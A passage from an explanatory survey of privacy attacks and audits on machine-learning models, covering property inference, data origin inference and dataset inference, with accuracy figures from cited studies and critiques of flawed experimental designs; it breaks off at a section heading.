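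This loses much of the information in the scores. In the worked example, all three models favour class A, so if the attacker converts the shadow models' answers in the same way, all three scores become 0.99 and the pair provides no evidence either way. Only patients whom the models classify differently affect the result. With two classes, each disagreement adds 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, to the divergence and each agreement adds nothing, so the attack effectively counts how often each shadow model disagrees with the target. But softening the scores no longer misleads the attacker, because it leaves the chosen class unchanged.

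An attacker who sees only labels can approximate confidence scores with extra queries. Suri and colleagues made ten copies of each record, added a little random noise to every feature, and averaged the labels the model returned. If seven of the ten copies are labeled "disease", the attacker uses 0.7 as the score. The copies get mixed labels only when the patient is close to the boundary between the classes. On census data, the attack's average accuracy was 82.5% with real confidence scores, 77.3% with single labels and 80.5% with noisy copies, which took ten times as many queries.

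### Why querying can beat reading the weights

Kahana and colleagues compare analyzing a neural network to analyzing an unfamiliar computer program. An analyst can read the program's binary code, which is like inspecting the network's weights, or run it on chosen inputs and observe the outputs, which is like querying the network. Running the program often works better. Neural networks are particularly hard to understand from their weights because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

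Besides reordering neurons, one can produce such sets by rescaling weights. Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights coming into a ReLU, along with its constant term, and halving the weights going out leaves the network's answers unchanged. The output of Ganju and colleagues' set-based meta-classifier doesn't depend on the order of neurons, but it can change under this rescaling. Neither reordering nor rescaling affects a query-based attack, because equivalent networks give the same answer for the same patient. The inputs and classes also keep a fixed order across models, so the attacker can compare answers directly.

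A meta-classifier also needs more examples to learn from weights than from query outputs. Suri and colleagues gave the weight-reading meta-classifier 16 times as many shadow models as the query attack. It still did worse in most tests, and they suggest this is because it has to discover which patterns in a huge space of parameters matter. *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* also reports that a meta-classifier did much worse on a neural network's weights than on its outputs, and attributes this to the equivalent orderings.

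Researchers have partly worked out, mathematically, how much an attacker loses by seeing only a network's answers. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network is built from analytic functions, a class of smooth functions that includes the sigmoid, then its answers to almost any choice of 2q + 1 queries determine its answers to every other possible input, where q is the number of parameters. A network with 40 inputs, middle layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and one output has 1,985 parameters, so 3,971 queries are enough. No finite number is enough for ReLU networks in general, because two of them can agree on every query and differ in a narrow spike between queries. Sarangi and colleagues show that enough random queries will still determine such a network approximately.

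These results assume exact outputs, which a web page that rounds scores to two decimal places does not provide. But the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole function. Determining whether women make up 50% or 20% of the training data only requires choosing between two possibilities, so a few hundred queries can be enough.

Reading a model's weights sometimes works better than querying it. Stock and colleagues scored their attacks by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average share and 1 for perfect estimates. Their best result was 0.86 with the weights and 0.72 with queries. They trained meta-classifiers for both on 1,800 shadow models, so reading weights may become more competitive when the attacker has enough examples. Queries also did badly in the wavy-hair test of Suri and colleagues, where the models were trained to detect open mouths, a trait almost uncorrelated with wavy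 hair. A network's middle layers may respond to hair without much effect on its final score.

An attacker with the weights can look for such traces by recording the activations of every layer as the model runs. Sarangi and colleagues proved that recording activations greatly reduces the number of queries needed to recover a network. For the network with 40 inputs, 41 queries would almost always be enough to recover every weight if its neurons are sigmoids, compared with the 3,971 that guarantee recovery of the function from final answers alone. They also built HiddenProbe, which predicts facts about a network from these recordings. Across their benchmarks, it outperformed methods that use only the final answers.

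## Accuracy on tables, images, text and graphs

How much a model's answers reveal depends heavily on the data. Suri and colleagues compared the KL attack with earlier attacks on five datasets: census records, hospital records, photographs of celebrities, X-rays of children's hands, and a citation network of computer-science papers. They split each dataset into two pools with no records in common. For each candidate distribution, they trained 250 target models on data from one pool and the attacker's 50 shadow models on data from the other, which was at most half the size. An attack's accuracy is the share of target models that it assigned to the right candidate.

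The candidates are 50% and 20% in every row below except the last. The n_leaked column is for the KL attack, and the next column gives the better of the threshold test and the meta-classifier of Zhang and colleagues.

| Data and task | Property | KL attack | n_leaked | Best earlier query attack | Reading the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: high or low income | Women | 89.8% | 2.1 | 53.4% | 78.6% |
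| Hospital: which of 20 procedures | Women | 89.3% | 2.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Hospital: which of 20 procedures | Hispanic patients | 78.4% | 0.8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Faces: smiling or not | Women | 89.6% | 2.1 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Faces: mouth open or not | High cheekbones | 84.6% | 1.4 | 50.0% | 95.8% |
| Faces: mouth open or not | Wavy hair | 56.8% | <0.1 | 52.0% | 92.0% |
| Hand X-rays: over 11 years old or not | Girls | 99.9% | 20.1 | 95.4% | 99.4% |
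| Citation network: subject of each paper | Mean degree 13 or 10 | 99.9% | 58.5 | 50.0% | 87.4% |

Except on X-rays, the earlier query attacks did little better than guessing. Anyone who had tested the hospital models with those attacks would have concluded that the models leaked no information about their training data.

On the hospital data, the KL attack was right 89.3% of the time for women, 86.8% for white patients and 78.4% for Hispanic patients. Yet Suri and colleagues write of "the lack of virtually any inference risk" there, and call the census the only table of records with non-trivial leakage. The figures are the better guide, and are unlikely to be misprints, because the n_leaked values reported beside them follow from these accuracies. The description does fit the three older attacks, none of which got above 51% in these tests, so they may have written it before they had results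 for the KL attack.

The n_leaked of 20.1 for X-rays is also odd. The formula gives about 12 for an accuracy of 99.9%, and 20.1 would require 99.998%, which can't be measured with only 500 target models. Most likely the attack made no mistakes, in which case the formula gives infinity and Suri and colleagues must have substituted a finite value.

X-ray models revealed properties of their training data even when they performed poorly. In a second test, the models distinguished girls' hands from boys' with only 65.8% accuracy. The KL attack still distinguished training sets in which 50% of the children were in the younger group from those in which 20% were, in 99.9% of cases. Suri and Evans, who had already found this dataset unusually revealing, could not explain why.

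On photographs, the attack's success depended heavily on the property being inferred. When the model's task was to detect open mouths, the attack did far better on cheekbones, which are correlated with open mouths in this collection, than on wavy hair.

The networks in these tests were fairly small. Liu and colleagues attacked three larger designs widely used for images (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19), again trying to distinguish a 50% share from a 20% share, with a meta-classifier on the models' outputs. Accuracy was 85–89% for the share of animals in CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 62–75% for the share of indoor scenes in Places, a collection of photographs of locations. It was 51–54% for the share of celebrities with arched eyebrows. Adding the distance measurements described earlier raised the eyebrow figures only to 60–63%.

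The classes probably explain part of this pattern. The attack did best on properties built into the labels. A CIFAR10 picture labelled "cat" shows an animal and one labelled "truck" doesn't, so changing the share of animals also changes how often each class appears in the training data. The same is true of indoor scenes. The attack nearly failed on arched eyebrows, which the celebrity models didn't have to predict.

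### Small differences and direct estimates

A gap of 30 percentage points is large. Suri and colleagues also kept one candidate at 50% women and moved the other from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Over these ten comparisons, the KL attack's accuracy on census data averaged 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points, so some comparisons must have been much closer to guessing. On X-rays, where the attack inferred the share of girls, its accuracy averaged 94.5%.

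Suri and Evans calculated how far apart two shares of a group had to be for the best attack available a year earlier to distinguish them with an average accuracy of at least 75%. The gap was 50 percentage points for women in both the census and the celebrity photographs, 60 points for white people in the census, and 20 points for girls in the X-rays. The best attack sometimes read the model's weights, so an attacker limited to queries would sometimes have needed a larger gap.

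Suri and Evans could recognise a census training set with no women, or no men, with close to 100% accuracy whatever the other candidate was, but they could not do the same with the photographs. They suggest this is because sex is a column in the census records, which the model uses directly, while an image classifier has to extract it from pixels and may never do so explicitly.

Asking for the share itself gives a more practical sense of what an attacker learns. Suri and Evans trained a weight-reading meta-classifier to return a percentage and reported its mean squared error. The square root of that figure is a typical error in percentage points:

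| Property | Typical error | Typical error of always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Girls in hand X-rays | 3 points | 20 points |
| Women in celebrity photographs | 17 points | 32 points |
| Women in the census | 23 points | 32 points |
| White people in the census | 30 points | 32 points |

The X-ray baseline is lower because the true shares in that test ranged only from 20% to 80%. A competitor could learn something useful about a clinic's patients from an estimate that was off by 3 points. With an error of 23 points, the attacker could often tell whether women were a small minority, but not much else. The estimates for women in the census mostly fell between 20% and 60%, even when the true share was far outside that range.

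### Graphs and text

The citation network gave some of the strongest results. Each model was a graph neural network, which classifies a paper using its own features and those of the papers it is linked to. When Suri and colleagues compared a mean degree of 13 with each of the other whole numbers from 9 to 17, the KL attack averaged 92.6% accuracy. Suri and Evans had earlier estimated the mean degree directly from the weights, with a typical error of about 0.6 links. The error was about 0.3 for networks with mean degrees of 12.5 and 13.5, values absent from the meta-classifier's training data.

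It is less certain that the attacks were detecting mean degree itself. Removing a network's most-cited papers to lower its mean degree also changes the network in other ways, and may alter its mix of subjects. A model could reflect any of these differences.

Zhang and colleagues obtained more modest results on a network of Amazon products, in which two products are linked if at least one reviewer rated both. Two parties, one of them the attacker, pool equal amounts of data. Books make up 33% of the attacker's products and either 33% or 67% of the other party's. The pooled training set is therefore either 33% or 50% books, a smaller difference than in the other party's data alone.

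The models predicted each product's average review score. When they sorted products only into good and bad, the attack was right 86% of the time, or 72% if the training data left out the product type. When they predicted one of 11 scores, its accuracy fell to 67%, or 61% without the product type. The meta-classifier may have overfitted in the 11-score case, because the extra numbers from each query, which could have helped the attack, also gave it more weights to fit from the same 100 shadow models.

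For text, Zhang and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, which classified Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or not. The attacker tried to infer whether the other party's reviews were mostly about pediatricians or mostly about ophthalmologists. With 200 queries, the attack was right 74% of the time, although the doctor's specialty was not an input to the model. This may have worked because reviews of the two specialties use different words.

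On tables, the same method's accuracy ranged from 59% to 98%. It did best on the share of high earners in an older set of census records, and was right 83% of the time about the share of women. That is much higher than the 53.4% that Suri and colleagues measured for this meta-classifier on newer census data. The tasks differed, and Zhang and colleagues attacked logistic regression, while Suri and colleagues attacked two-layer neural networks. In experiments with an artificial attribute added to the older census data, Zhang and colleagues averaged 84.5% against logistic regression and 71.3% against neural networks, so part of the gap probably comes from the simpler model.

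The lowest of these figures should not carry much weight. Zhang and colleagues appear to have tested each attack on 100 target models, half from each candidate. Random guessing on 100 models scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a result of 59% could be luck.

A more recent text experiment needed no shadow models. In multitask learning, one network, the "shared representation", converts each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small separate classifier for each task works from that list. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* tests whether someone who can obtain embeddings can tell which tasks the network learned. The tasks were topics on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 70 topics in training and 70 left out.

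1. The attacker collects 16 new posts on a topic, none of them from the training data, and obtains their embeddings.
2. For each pair of posts the attacker multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is far from zero when the embeddings point in similar or opposite directions.
3. The attacker averages the size of these results over all pairs. Posts on a topic that the network learned tend to score higher.
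4. The attacker guesses that the half of the topics with the highest scores were in training.

This was right 85.9% of the time. Using twice as many posts, taken from the training data itself, raised accuracy only to 87%. But the last step assumes that exactly half the topics were in training, which an outsider would not know. When it flagged only the top tenth of scores, the attack found 19.6% of the trained topics and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others.

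Training also pushed the network to learn these topics, since each had its own classifier to detect it. Results were much weaker when each task was a person. For celebrities whose photographs were in the training data, the attack reached 52.4% accuracy with four new photographs and 80% with eight photographs from the training data, so it seems to have mostly detected memorization of particular photographs.

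### When the attacker knows less

Attackers in most of these experiments know how the target was trained and can imitate that training. For this reason, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) calls attacks that feed a model's outputs to a meta-classifier "grey-box" rather than black-box. Suri and colleagues tested the KL attack with less of this knowledge. The accuracies below, like the 82.5% for women in the census, are averages over a range of shares, not results for 50% against 20%.

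Using fewer shadow models lowered accuracy moderately. For women in the census, five shadow models per candidate gave 73.0%, 50 gave 82.5% and 400 gave 89.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose similarly, from 73.9% to 89.2%. On X-rays, five models were nearly enough, with 97.3%.

Guessing the wrong type of model can reduce accuracy more. Suri and colleagues tried every combination of four types on the census data: random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), linear models, two-layer neural networks, and three-layer neural networks.

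| Target model | Attacker uses forests | Attacker uses linear models | Attacker uses two-layer networks | Attacker uses three-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Linear model | 93.2% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.7% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Three-layer network | 69.3% | 56.3% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

In this comparison, forests and linear models count as low-capacity, meaning that they can learn only simpler patterns, and the two neural networks count as high-capacity. Accuracy averaged 86.9% when the attacker's models and the target were in the same capacity group and 72.7% when they were in different groups.

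Using the wrong group lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 19 points when the target was a neural network, but by only about 9 when it was a forest or a linear model. An attacker who doesn't know the target's type can therefore do reasonably well by always using three-layer networks, whose accuracy never fell below 80.8%. Keeping the type of model secret would not have protected any of these targets from that strategy.

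Image classifiers often start from a feature extractor, a network already trained to turn pictures into useful numbers. When the attacker and the trainer used the same extractor, accuracy at inferring the share of girls in the X-ray data averaged 96.7%. It fell to 91.2% when the trainer built a network from scratch and the attacker did not. The similar mismatch described earlier, on celebrity photographs, lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 71.0% and n_leaked from 3.2 to 0.5. Part of that loss may be because the attacker's models were also worse at the task itself, with about 82% accuracy compared with 92%.

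Accuracy fell moderately when the model returned only its chosen class, without confidence scores. It dropped from 85.3% to 77.8% for the share of women in the photographs and from 99.8% to 96.3% for the share of younger children in the X-rays. In the photographs, most of the loss came at shares such as 20% and 80%. At 0%, 10% and 100% the attack did about as well as before, so hiding the scores does little to protect a trainer whose data are extremely lopsided.

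### How flawed designs inflated early results

Several early accuracy figures are too high because the two groups of models differed in more than the property being inferred. For example, when the attacker's records overlap with the trainer's, a meta-classifier can recognise the shared records instead of the property.

Suri and Evans tested models that detect botnets, trying to tell whether a model had been trained on networks with an average clustering coefficient below 0.0061 or above 0.0071. When the attacker and the trainer drew their networks from the same pool, the meta-classifier was almost always right, even when it was trained on only ten shadow models. When they drew from separate pools, its accuracy was about 51%.

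Unequal dataset sizes cause a different problem. Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 hospital records, half of them from women, and wants a version with 20% women. The easy way is to discard 3,750 of the women's records, which leaves 6,250 in total. Models trained on the smaller set will tend to be less accurate, and an attack that relies on this difference will seem to have detected the share of women. It would fail on a model trained on 10,000 records, 20% of them from women.

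The class balance can shift in the same way. If the disease is rarer in women, removing women makes it more common in the training data, and the model will predict it more often. Suri and Evans kept the class balance fixed to rule this out. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes a clue a real attacker might be able to use, since a hospital with fewer women might well have a higher disease rate. The clue helps only if the attacker can rule out other reasons for the higher rate.

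These corrections greatly reduced one of the best-known results. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy at telling census data with 38% women from data with 65%. Suri and Evans closely reproduced that figure with the original design. With separate pools, equal sizes and a fixed class balance, the same attack was right 62% of the time, and the threshold test, which takes much less computation, did just as well. Suri and Evans made the changes together, so it is unclear how much each flaw contributed. In another test from Ganju and colleagues' paper, telling data with no white people from data that were 87% white still worked 99.9% of the time after the corrections.

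The corrected figures reflect only the attacks available at the time. The KL attack reached 89.8% accuracy on census data under similarly strict conditions, though with newer records and a wider gap between the shares.

### What the experiments leave untested

Even in the stricter experiments, the attacker's data came from the same collection as the trainer's. Suri and colleagues note that the Texas records were processed hospital by hospital, which made the attacker's and trainer's data highly similar. They did not test attackers with limited access to such data, leaving that to future work. They say researchers have so far shown that these attacks work only in very controlled settings.

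The experiments mostly removed the attacker's advantages one at a time. In the test on photographs that gave 77.8% accuracy without confidence scores, the attacker still had the right type of model. In the test that gave 71.0% without a matching feature extractor, the attacker could still see the scores. An outsider querying a commercial service might have neither the right type of model nor the scores, and might not know how many records the company had or whether it had adjusted the model after training. The combined loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller than the separate losses suggest.

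The computation needed to train so many shadow models also limits how practical these attacks are, as Bai (2026) argues in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*. Training 100 two-layer networks on census records is easy, but almost no one could train 100 copies of a large commercial model. Even the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG classifiers that Liu and colleagues attacked are small by current standards.

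Joint training may give an attacker more information than a finished model does. Bai studies vertical federated learning, in which organisations hold different information about the same people and train a model together without sharing their records. In one example, an online shop and a bank build a model to predict who will repay a loan, and the shop tries to learn the distribution of the bank's education data across their shared customers. The parties exchange intermediate results during training, and Bai found that the magnitudes of these results, measured as vector lengths, can reflect the share of people with a given property.

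## Testing whether a named source contributed data

Property inference would miss a clinic that supplied only a few of the hospital's records. Data origin inference tests for the clinic directly. It queries the model with other records from the clinic and compares the responses with those that models usually give to records from sources that did or did not contribute.

### Data origin inference, step by step

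Xu and Li designed the method for developers, who may take over a pretrained model without a record of its data sources and need to know whether a faulty source contributed data. Besides the clinic's records, the tester needs auxiliary data from many other clinics that did not contribute to the target model's training set.

1. The tester sorts the auxiliary records by clinic and divides the clinics into "members" and "non-members".
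2. The tester splits each member clinic's records into two parts, trains a shadow model on one part and holds back the other.
3. The tester submits the held-back records and the non-member clinics' records to the shadow model. All of these records are new to it, but it has trained on other records from the member clinics.
4. For each clinic, the tester divides the shadow model's outputs into groups of a fixed size, called bags, and reduces each bag to summary statistics, such as the mean, the variance and several percentiles.
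5. The tester labels each summary "member" or "non-member" and trains a meta-classifier on them.
6. The tester submits the suspected clinic's records to the target model, summarises the outputs in the same way, and gives the summary to the meta-classifier.

Because of the split in step 2, the meta-classifier learns only how a model responds to new records from a source in the model's training data, not how it responds to the training records themselves. Bags are needed because the model's output for a single patient is noisy. Accuracy rose with bag size, though it fluctuated for bags of ten records or fewer.

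Xu and Li assume white-box access, so the "outputs" in these steps can come from any layer of the network. They also tried the final layer alone, which is closer to what a black-box tester sees.

| Source tested | Model's task | Best layer | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users | Labelling photographs | 94.56% | 91.83% |
| Restaurants | Labelling photographs | 82.19% | 79.45% |
| Authors of reviews | Positive or negative review | 98.96% | 93.24% |
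| Businesses reviewed | Positive or negative review | 91.89% | 83.81% |
| Films reviewed | Positive or negative review | 84.18% | 78.19% |
| US counties | Predicting income from census data | 86.09% | 85.31% |

Some of the printed figures disagree. The abstract and introduction both give five kinds of source, but the results table has six, including restaurants, which the abstract omits. The introduction gives a range of 83.19% to 98.96%, while the table's minimum is 82.19%. The table also lists the gap between the two film figures as 0.3170, although they differ by 0.0599. These look like misprints and don't change the overall findings much.

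The make-up of the test sets could matter more. For phone users, Xu and Li set aside 411 contributors and only 42 non-contributors, and for review authors 506 and 42. If the tests kept those proportions, always answering "contributed" would be right 90.7% of the time for phone users and 92.3% for review authors, almost as often as the final-layer test. Xu and Li compare their method with random guessing and with membership inference on single records, but not with this constant answer. The restaurant (133 and 125) and film (374 and 378) sets were nearly balanced, so their final-layer accuracies of 78–79%, though the lowest in the table, are better evidence that a model's answers can reveal a source.

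### Inspecting a hosted model

A customer who buys a custom model usually can't see its training data. In *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (machine learning as a service), Xu, Xu and Chen (2023) consider a customer who pays for a classifier of shopping reviews and gives the data provider a list of local shops that the training data must cover. The provider may lie about having collected reviews of those shops. The customer can't tell from the model's performance, because a model trained on free public data might perform just as well.

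The proposed solution is a third party, the inspector, who obtains a few reviews of each listed shop and runs data origin inference on the finished model. In a trial with film reviews, the inspector was right about individual films up to 87% of the time. The inspector can also estimate how varied the data are, which matters because a provider who promised reviews from across a city could save money by collecting them from a single block. To do this, the inspector tests a random sample of shops, keeps those that seem to have contributed, and measures how similar their reviews are. Any mistakes about which shops contributed carry over into this estimate.

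Xu and colleagues assume that the inspector receives the outputs of every layer, which hosted services don't normally provide. A dishonest provider might also replace the missing reviews with reviews of similar shops nearby, a case their trial did not include.

### Audits on behalf of one user

The source can also be a single person who wants to know whether a company trained a model on their messages. *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) presents an audit for this case that needs only a list of the model's predicted words, ranked by likelihood, and not their probabilities.

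The auditor submits the user's own texts and records the rank the model gives each word the user wrote. If the user's data include "I love you" with the French translation "Je t'aime", a translation model might rank "Je" second and "t'aime" 213th. The auditor counts how many ranks fall in each of several ranges, and a meta-classifier trained on ten shadow models predicts whether the resulting histogram is a contributor's. Most of the evidence comes from rare words, because a model ranks them much higher in a sentence it has trained on than in a new one, while common words get about the same rank in both.

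Song and Shmatikov tested this kind of audit on models that predicted the next word of Reddit comments, translated TED talks, or wrote replies in film dialogue, each trained on 300 people's text. With the model's full ranking of the vocabulary, the audit made no mistakes. On the Reddit model, accuracy fell to 97.0% with only the top 500 words, 60.5% with the top 50 and 54.5% with the top one. The audit was more accurate on the translation model, at 92.8% with the top 50 words and 72.3% with one. It was less reliable when models were trained on more people's text. With 4,000 Reddit users, fewer than 80% of the people it flagged had contributed, and results were worse with 10,000.

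The perfect scores came from querying with texts that the model had trained on. When Song and Shmatikov mixed in other texts by the same users, the audit missed many more contributors, and on the translation task it found almost none once half the texts were new. It still scored most contributors above most non-contributors, so a cut-off calibrated on such mixtures might have found more contributors. The audit seems mainly to detect memorised sentences, and is closer to membership inference on many records at once than to identifying a person's writing style.

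Speech recognisers usually return only a transcript. In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019) compared each transcript with what the speaker had said, and recorded their similarity, any missing or extra characters, the length of the clip and the speaking speed. A meta-classifier trained on summaries of these features correctly judged whether a user had contributed training data for 78.8% of users, or 75.4% with nine clips per user. Accuracy dropped to 66.9% when the target model was trained on recordings of TED talks and the shadow model on a different collection.

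Miao and colleagues also tried their auditor on Apple's Siri and reported an accuracy of 89.76%, but the trial provides almost no evidence about Siri. Of the 58 samples, six came from the owner of one iPhone, whom they counted as a contributor, and 52 came from speakers in LibriSpeech, a public collection, whom they counted as non-contributors. Answering "did not contribute" every time would have been right for 52 of 58, or 89.66%. When the auditor flagged a sample as a contributor's, it was right 58% of the time. The owner's recordings also differed from the public ones in many ways besides their possible use by Apple, and Miao and colleagues could not confirm that Apple had trained on them.

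### Dataset inference

Sometimes the tester has the records that someone may have used. For example, a company might suspect that a rival trained on its stolen dataset or copied its model. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed pooling the weak signals from many such records into one statistical test in *Dataset Inference*.

Maini and colleagues explain why pooling helps with a simple linear classifier. Each record has some features that determine its class and D features that are pure noise with variance σ². During training, the classifier adds a little of every record's noise to its weights, which makes it more confident about its training records by Dσ² on average. The noise from all the other records hides this difference for any one record. With 900 noise features and 50,000 training records, they calculate that a test on one record is right 52.6% of the time, while dataset inference,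 which pools many records, is almost always right.

That second figure requires testing all 50,000 records, which an owner who wants to keep the data private will not reveal. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, derived what happens with fewer. If the owner tests k of the m training records, the chance of wrongly accusing someone who trained on separate data from the same distribution is

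1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the same example, this gives 44% for ten records and 7% for a thousand.

Deep networks memorise more than this linear model, so in practice the test can work with fewer records. When the model returns only labels, Maini and colleagues run the test as follows.

1. The owner takes a private image and adds more and more noise in a random direction until the suspect model changes its answer. The amount of noise estimates how far the image is from the boundary between classes. Training tends to push a model's own examples away from that boundary.
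2. The owner repeats this with 30 random directions, which gives 30 distances per image, and does the same for public images.
3. A scoring model, which the owner has trained in advance on the owner's own classifier, turns each image's distances into one score.
4. The owner compares the average scores of the private and public images with a t-test. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference this large if there were no real difference between the two groups.

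On CIFAR10, a test using ten private images gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model with a different architecture trained on the stolen data, and about 10⁻⁴ for a model trained on labels obtained by querying the owner's model. The p-value was 0.675 for a control model that used neither. Testing 100 images took up to 30,000 queries.

A thief can evade the test, but the model loses some accuracy. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the stolen images after altering each one slightly to fool the model. This technique, called adversarial training, moves the model's decision boundaries. The p-value rose to 0.15, too high to support an accusation, while accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

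#### Language models and image generators

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, used three methods to test whether 25 language models had been trained on particular datasets. Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. The version of dataset inference closest to the original compares the suspected texts with texts known not to be in the model's training data. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile, a large public text collection whose training and test portions are very similar, but it gave false positives when the two sets of texts differed in ways unrelated to training. A second method, which replaces the unseen texts with artificial ones, was right in 12 of the 32 cases. The third checks whether showing the model one example from the dataset helps it predict another. The theory is that this helps less if the model was trained on the dataset.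 This method gave a positive result in all 32 cases, and so was right in 16.

Unseen texts or images from the same source are often hard to find. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) test image generators using substitutes, which they make by having a different kind of generator paraphrase each suspected picture. Generated pictures contain small artefacts that would distinguish them from the originals, so the researchers also pass the originals through part of the paraphrasing generator to add similar artefacts. They then estimate what fraction of the pictures the developer used. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the procedure took 42.5 minutes on an A100 chip, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train one shadow model. They did not test the case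 in which the developer used none of the pictures, which is the case that matters most to someone falsely accused.

#### Tabular foundation models

The most recent extension is to tabular foundation models, which developers train on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, such a model predicts the missing labels in other rows without further training. Several companies now sell access to these models, and the owner of a table may want to know whether a model was trained on it.

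*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) found that familiar signals such as the model's average error revealed little about whether it had trained on a given table. The paper's auditor instead alters the inputs in 20 ways and combines the model's responses into a fingerprint of up to 678 numbers for each table. One alteration copies the rows to be predicted into the labelled examples, but with wrong labels. A model that has never seen the table will probably repeat the wrong labels, but one that trained on it may still give the right ones.

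They ran two kinds of audit. An outsider has only tables known to be absent from the training data, and checks whether the suspected table's fingerprint is unusual compared with the fingerprints of those tables. A developer auditing its own model knows which tables it used, and can train a classifier on both used and unused tables. The scores below are AUCs, meaning the probability that a test ranks a random table from the training data above a random table absent from it, so guessing gives 0.50. The "blind" columns repeat each audit on a model that trained on none of the tables.

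| Model | Outsider's audit | Blind | Developer's audit | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| TabDPT | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The abstract reports an AUC of 0.99, but a data owner outside the company could get 0.65 at best. Both audits revealed almost nothing about two of the four models. One of these, nanoTabPFN, was trained only on artificial tables, and the other was trained on real ones only in a final stage. When Wahdany and colleagues retrained nanoTabPFN on real tables, the AUC of the developer's audit rose to 0.92. Making the model much larger did not have this effect.

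### When the developer used a similar source

A false accusation can also arise when two clinics have indistinguishable patients. If the hospital trained its model only on records from a clinic a few streets away from the suspected one, with the same kinds of patients and the same record-keeping software, the model may respond to the suspected clinic's records as if it had been trained on them. Data origin inference is especially prone to this error because it tests how the model responds to a source's data in general, rather than whether the model memorized particular records.

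Two results in Xu and Li's experiments suggest that their meta-classifier partly detected something other than contribution. On reviews, it did about as well with the input embeddings (the numbers that represent a text before the network's main layers process it) as with the main layers. For businesses, it did better. Xu and Li infer that the inputs alone were enough to distinguish contributors from non-contributors. If so, a high score may not reflect what the model learned from a source.

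The other hint is that, in the photographs, the correlation between whether a phone user had contributed and the label was 0.97 for "building" and 0.83 for "paddle". Xu and Li suggest that a high correlation makes a source easier for the model to memorise. It could equally mean that the two groups of users photographed different things, and a meta-classifier could then separate them by subject matter.

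Wahdany and colleagues found a related effect in tables. They fitted a statistical model to each real table, generated artificial rows with similar column distributions and correlations, and trained on those rows. Their audit could still detect which real tables the developer had used. Since the signal remained after every row was replaced, someone else's table with the same structure could presumably produce it too.

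Dataset inference has produced false accusations. In the test by Maini and colleagues, the control model had trained on the same public images used to build the scoring model, which Szyller and colleagues noticed could make the test look better than it was. They therefore split the CIFAR10 training images at random into two halves, gave one to the owner and trained an independent model on the other. The test flagged the independent model as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ from ten images, and the p-value fell further as they added images. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports the same result and warns that two firms could innocently buy similar data from one vendor. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), dataset inference misjudged every case tested, which the paper attributes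 to models learning similar features from different data.

But similarity between the two models doesn't fully explain the result. The independent model had seen neither the owner's images nor the public ones, so if both sets were random draws from the same collection, its outputs on them should have been similar, no matter how much it resembled the owner's model. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference, but it doesn't identify the cause. Here, such a large difference after ten images suggests that the two sets, or the way the test scored them, differed for some reason unrelated to theft.

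#### Choosing controls

Testers can use three kinds of comparison to narrow down the cause.

The simplest is with similar sources that did not contribute. For the clinic, these would be other clinics in the same city with similar patients and the same software. The tester runs the same test on all of them and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

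Wahdany and colleagues use this formula for their outsider's audit. With 19 control clinics, the smallest possible p-value is 5%, and reaching 1% requires 99. The tester also has to know that the control clinics did not contribute data, which may be as hard to establish as whether the named source did.

A second comparison is with a model that is known not to have used the source, like the blind model in the table above. Suppose the accuracies are:

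| | Clinic's records | Control clinics' records |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model | 88% | 84% |
| Model that used none of these clinics | 87% | 84% |

The hospital's model does four points better on the clinic's records than on the controls'. The other model does three points better, so most of the gap exists because the clinic's patients are easier to diagnose. If the remaining point is more than chance would produce, it could reflect the clinic's data or the data of another clinic a few streets away.

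Only the third comparison can rule out that neighbour. The tester compares records that the hospital might have obtained with records that the same clinic never released. Training on the neighbour's patients would improve the model equally on both sets. The tester needs the suspected records themselves, and the comparison works only if the model has memorised something about individual records. The withheld records must also be chosen at random. If they are the newest ones, the test may instead detect a change in the clinic's patients over time.

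### How often a positive result is true

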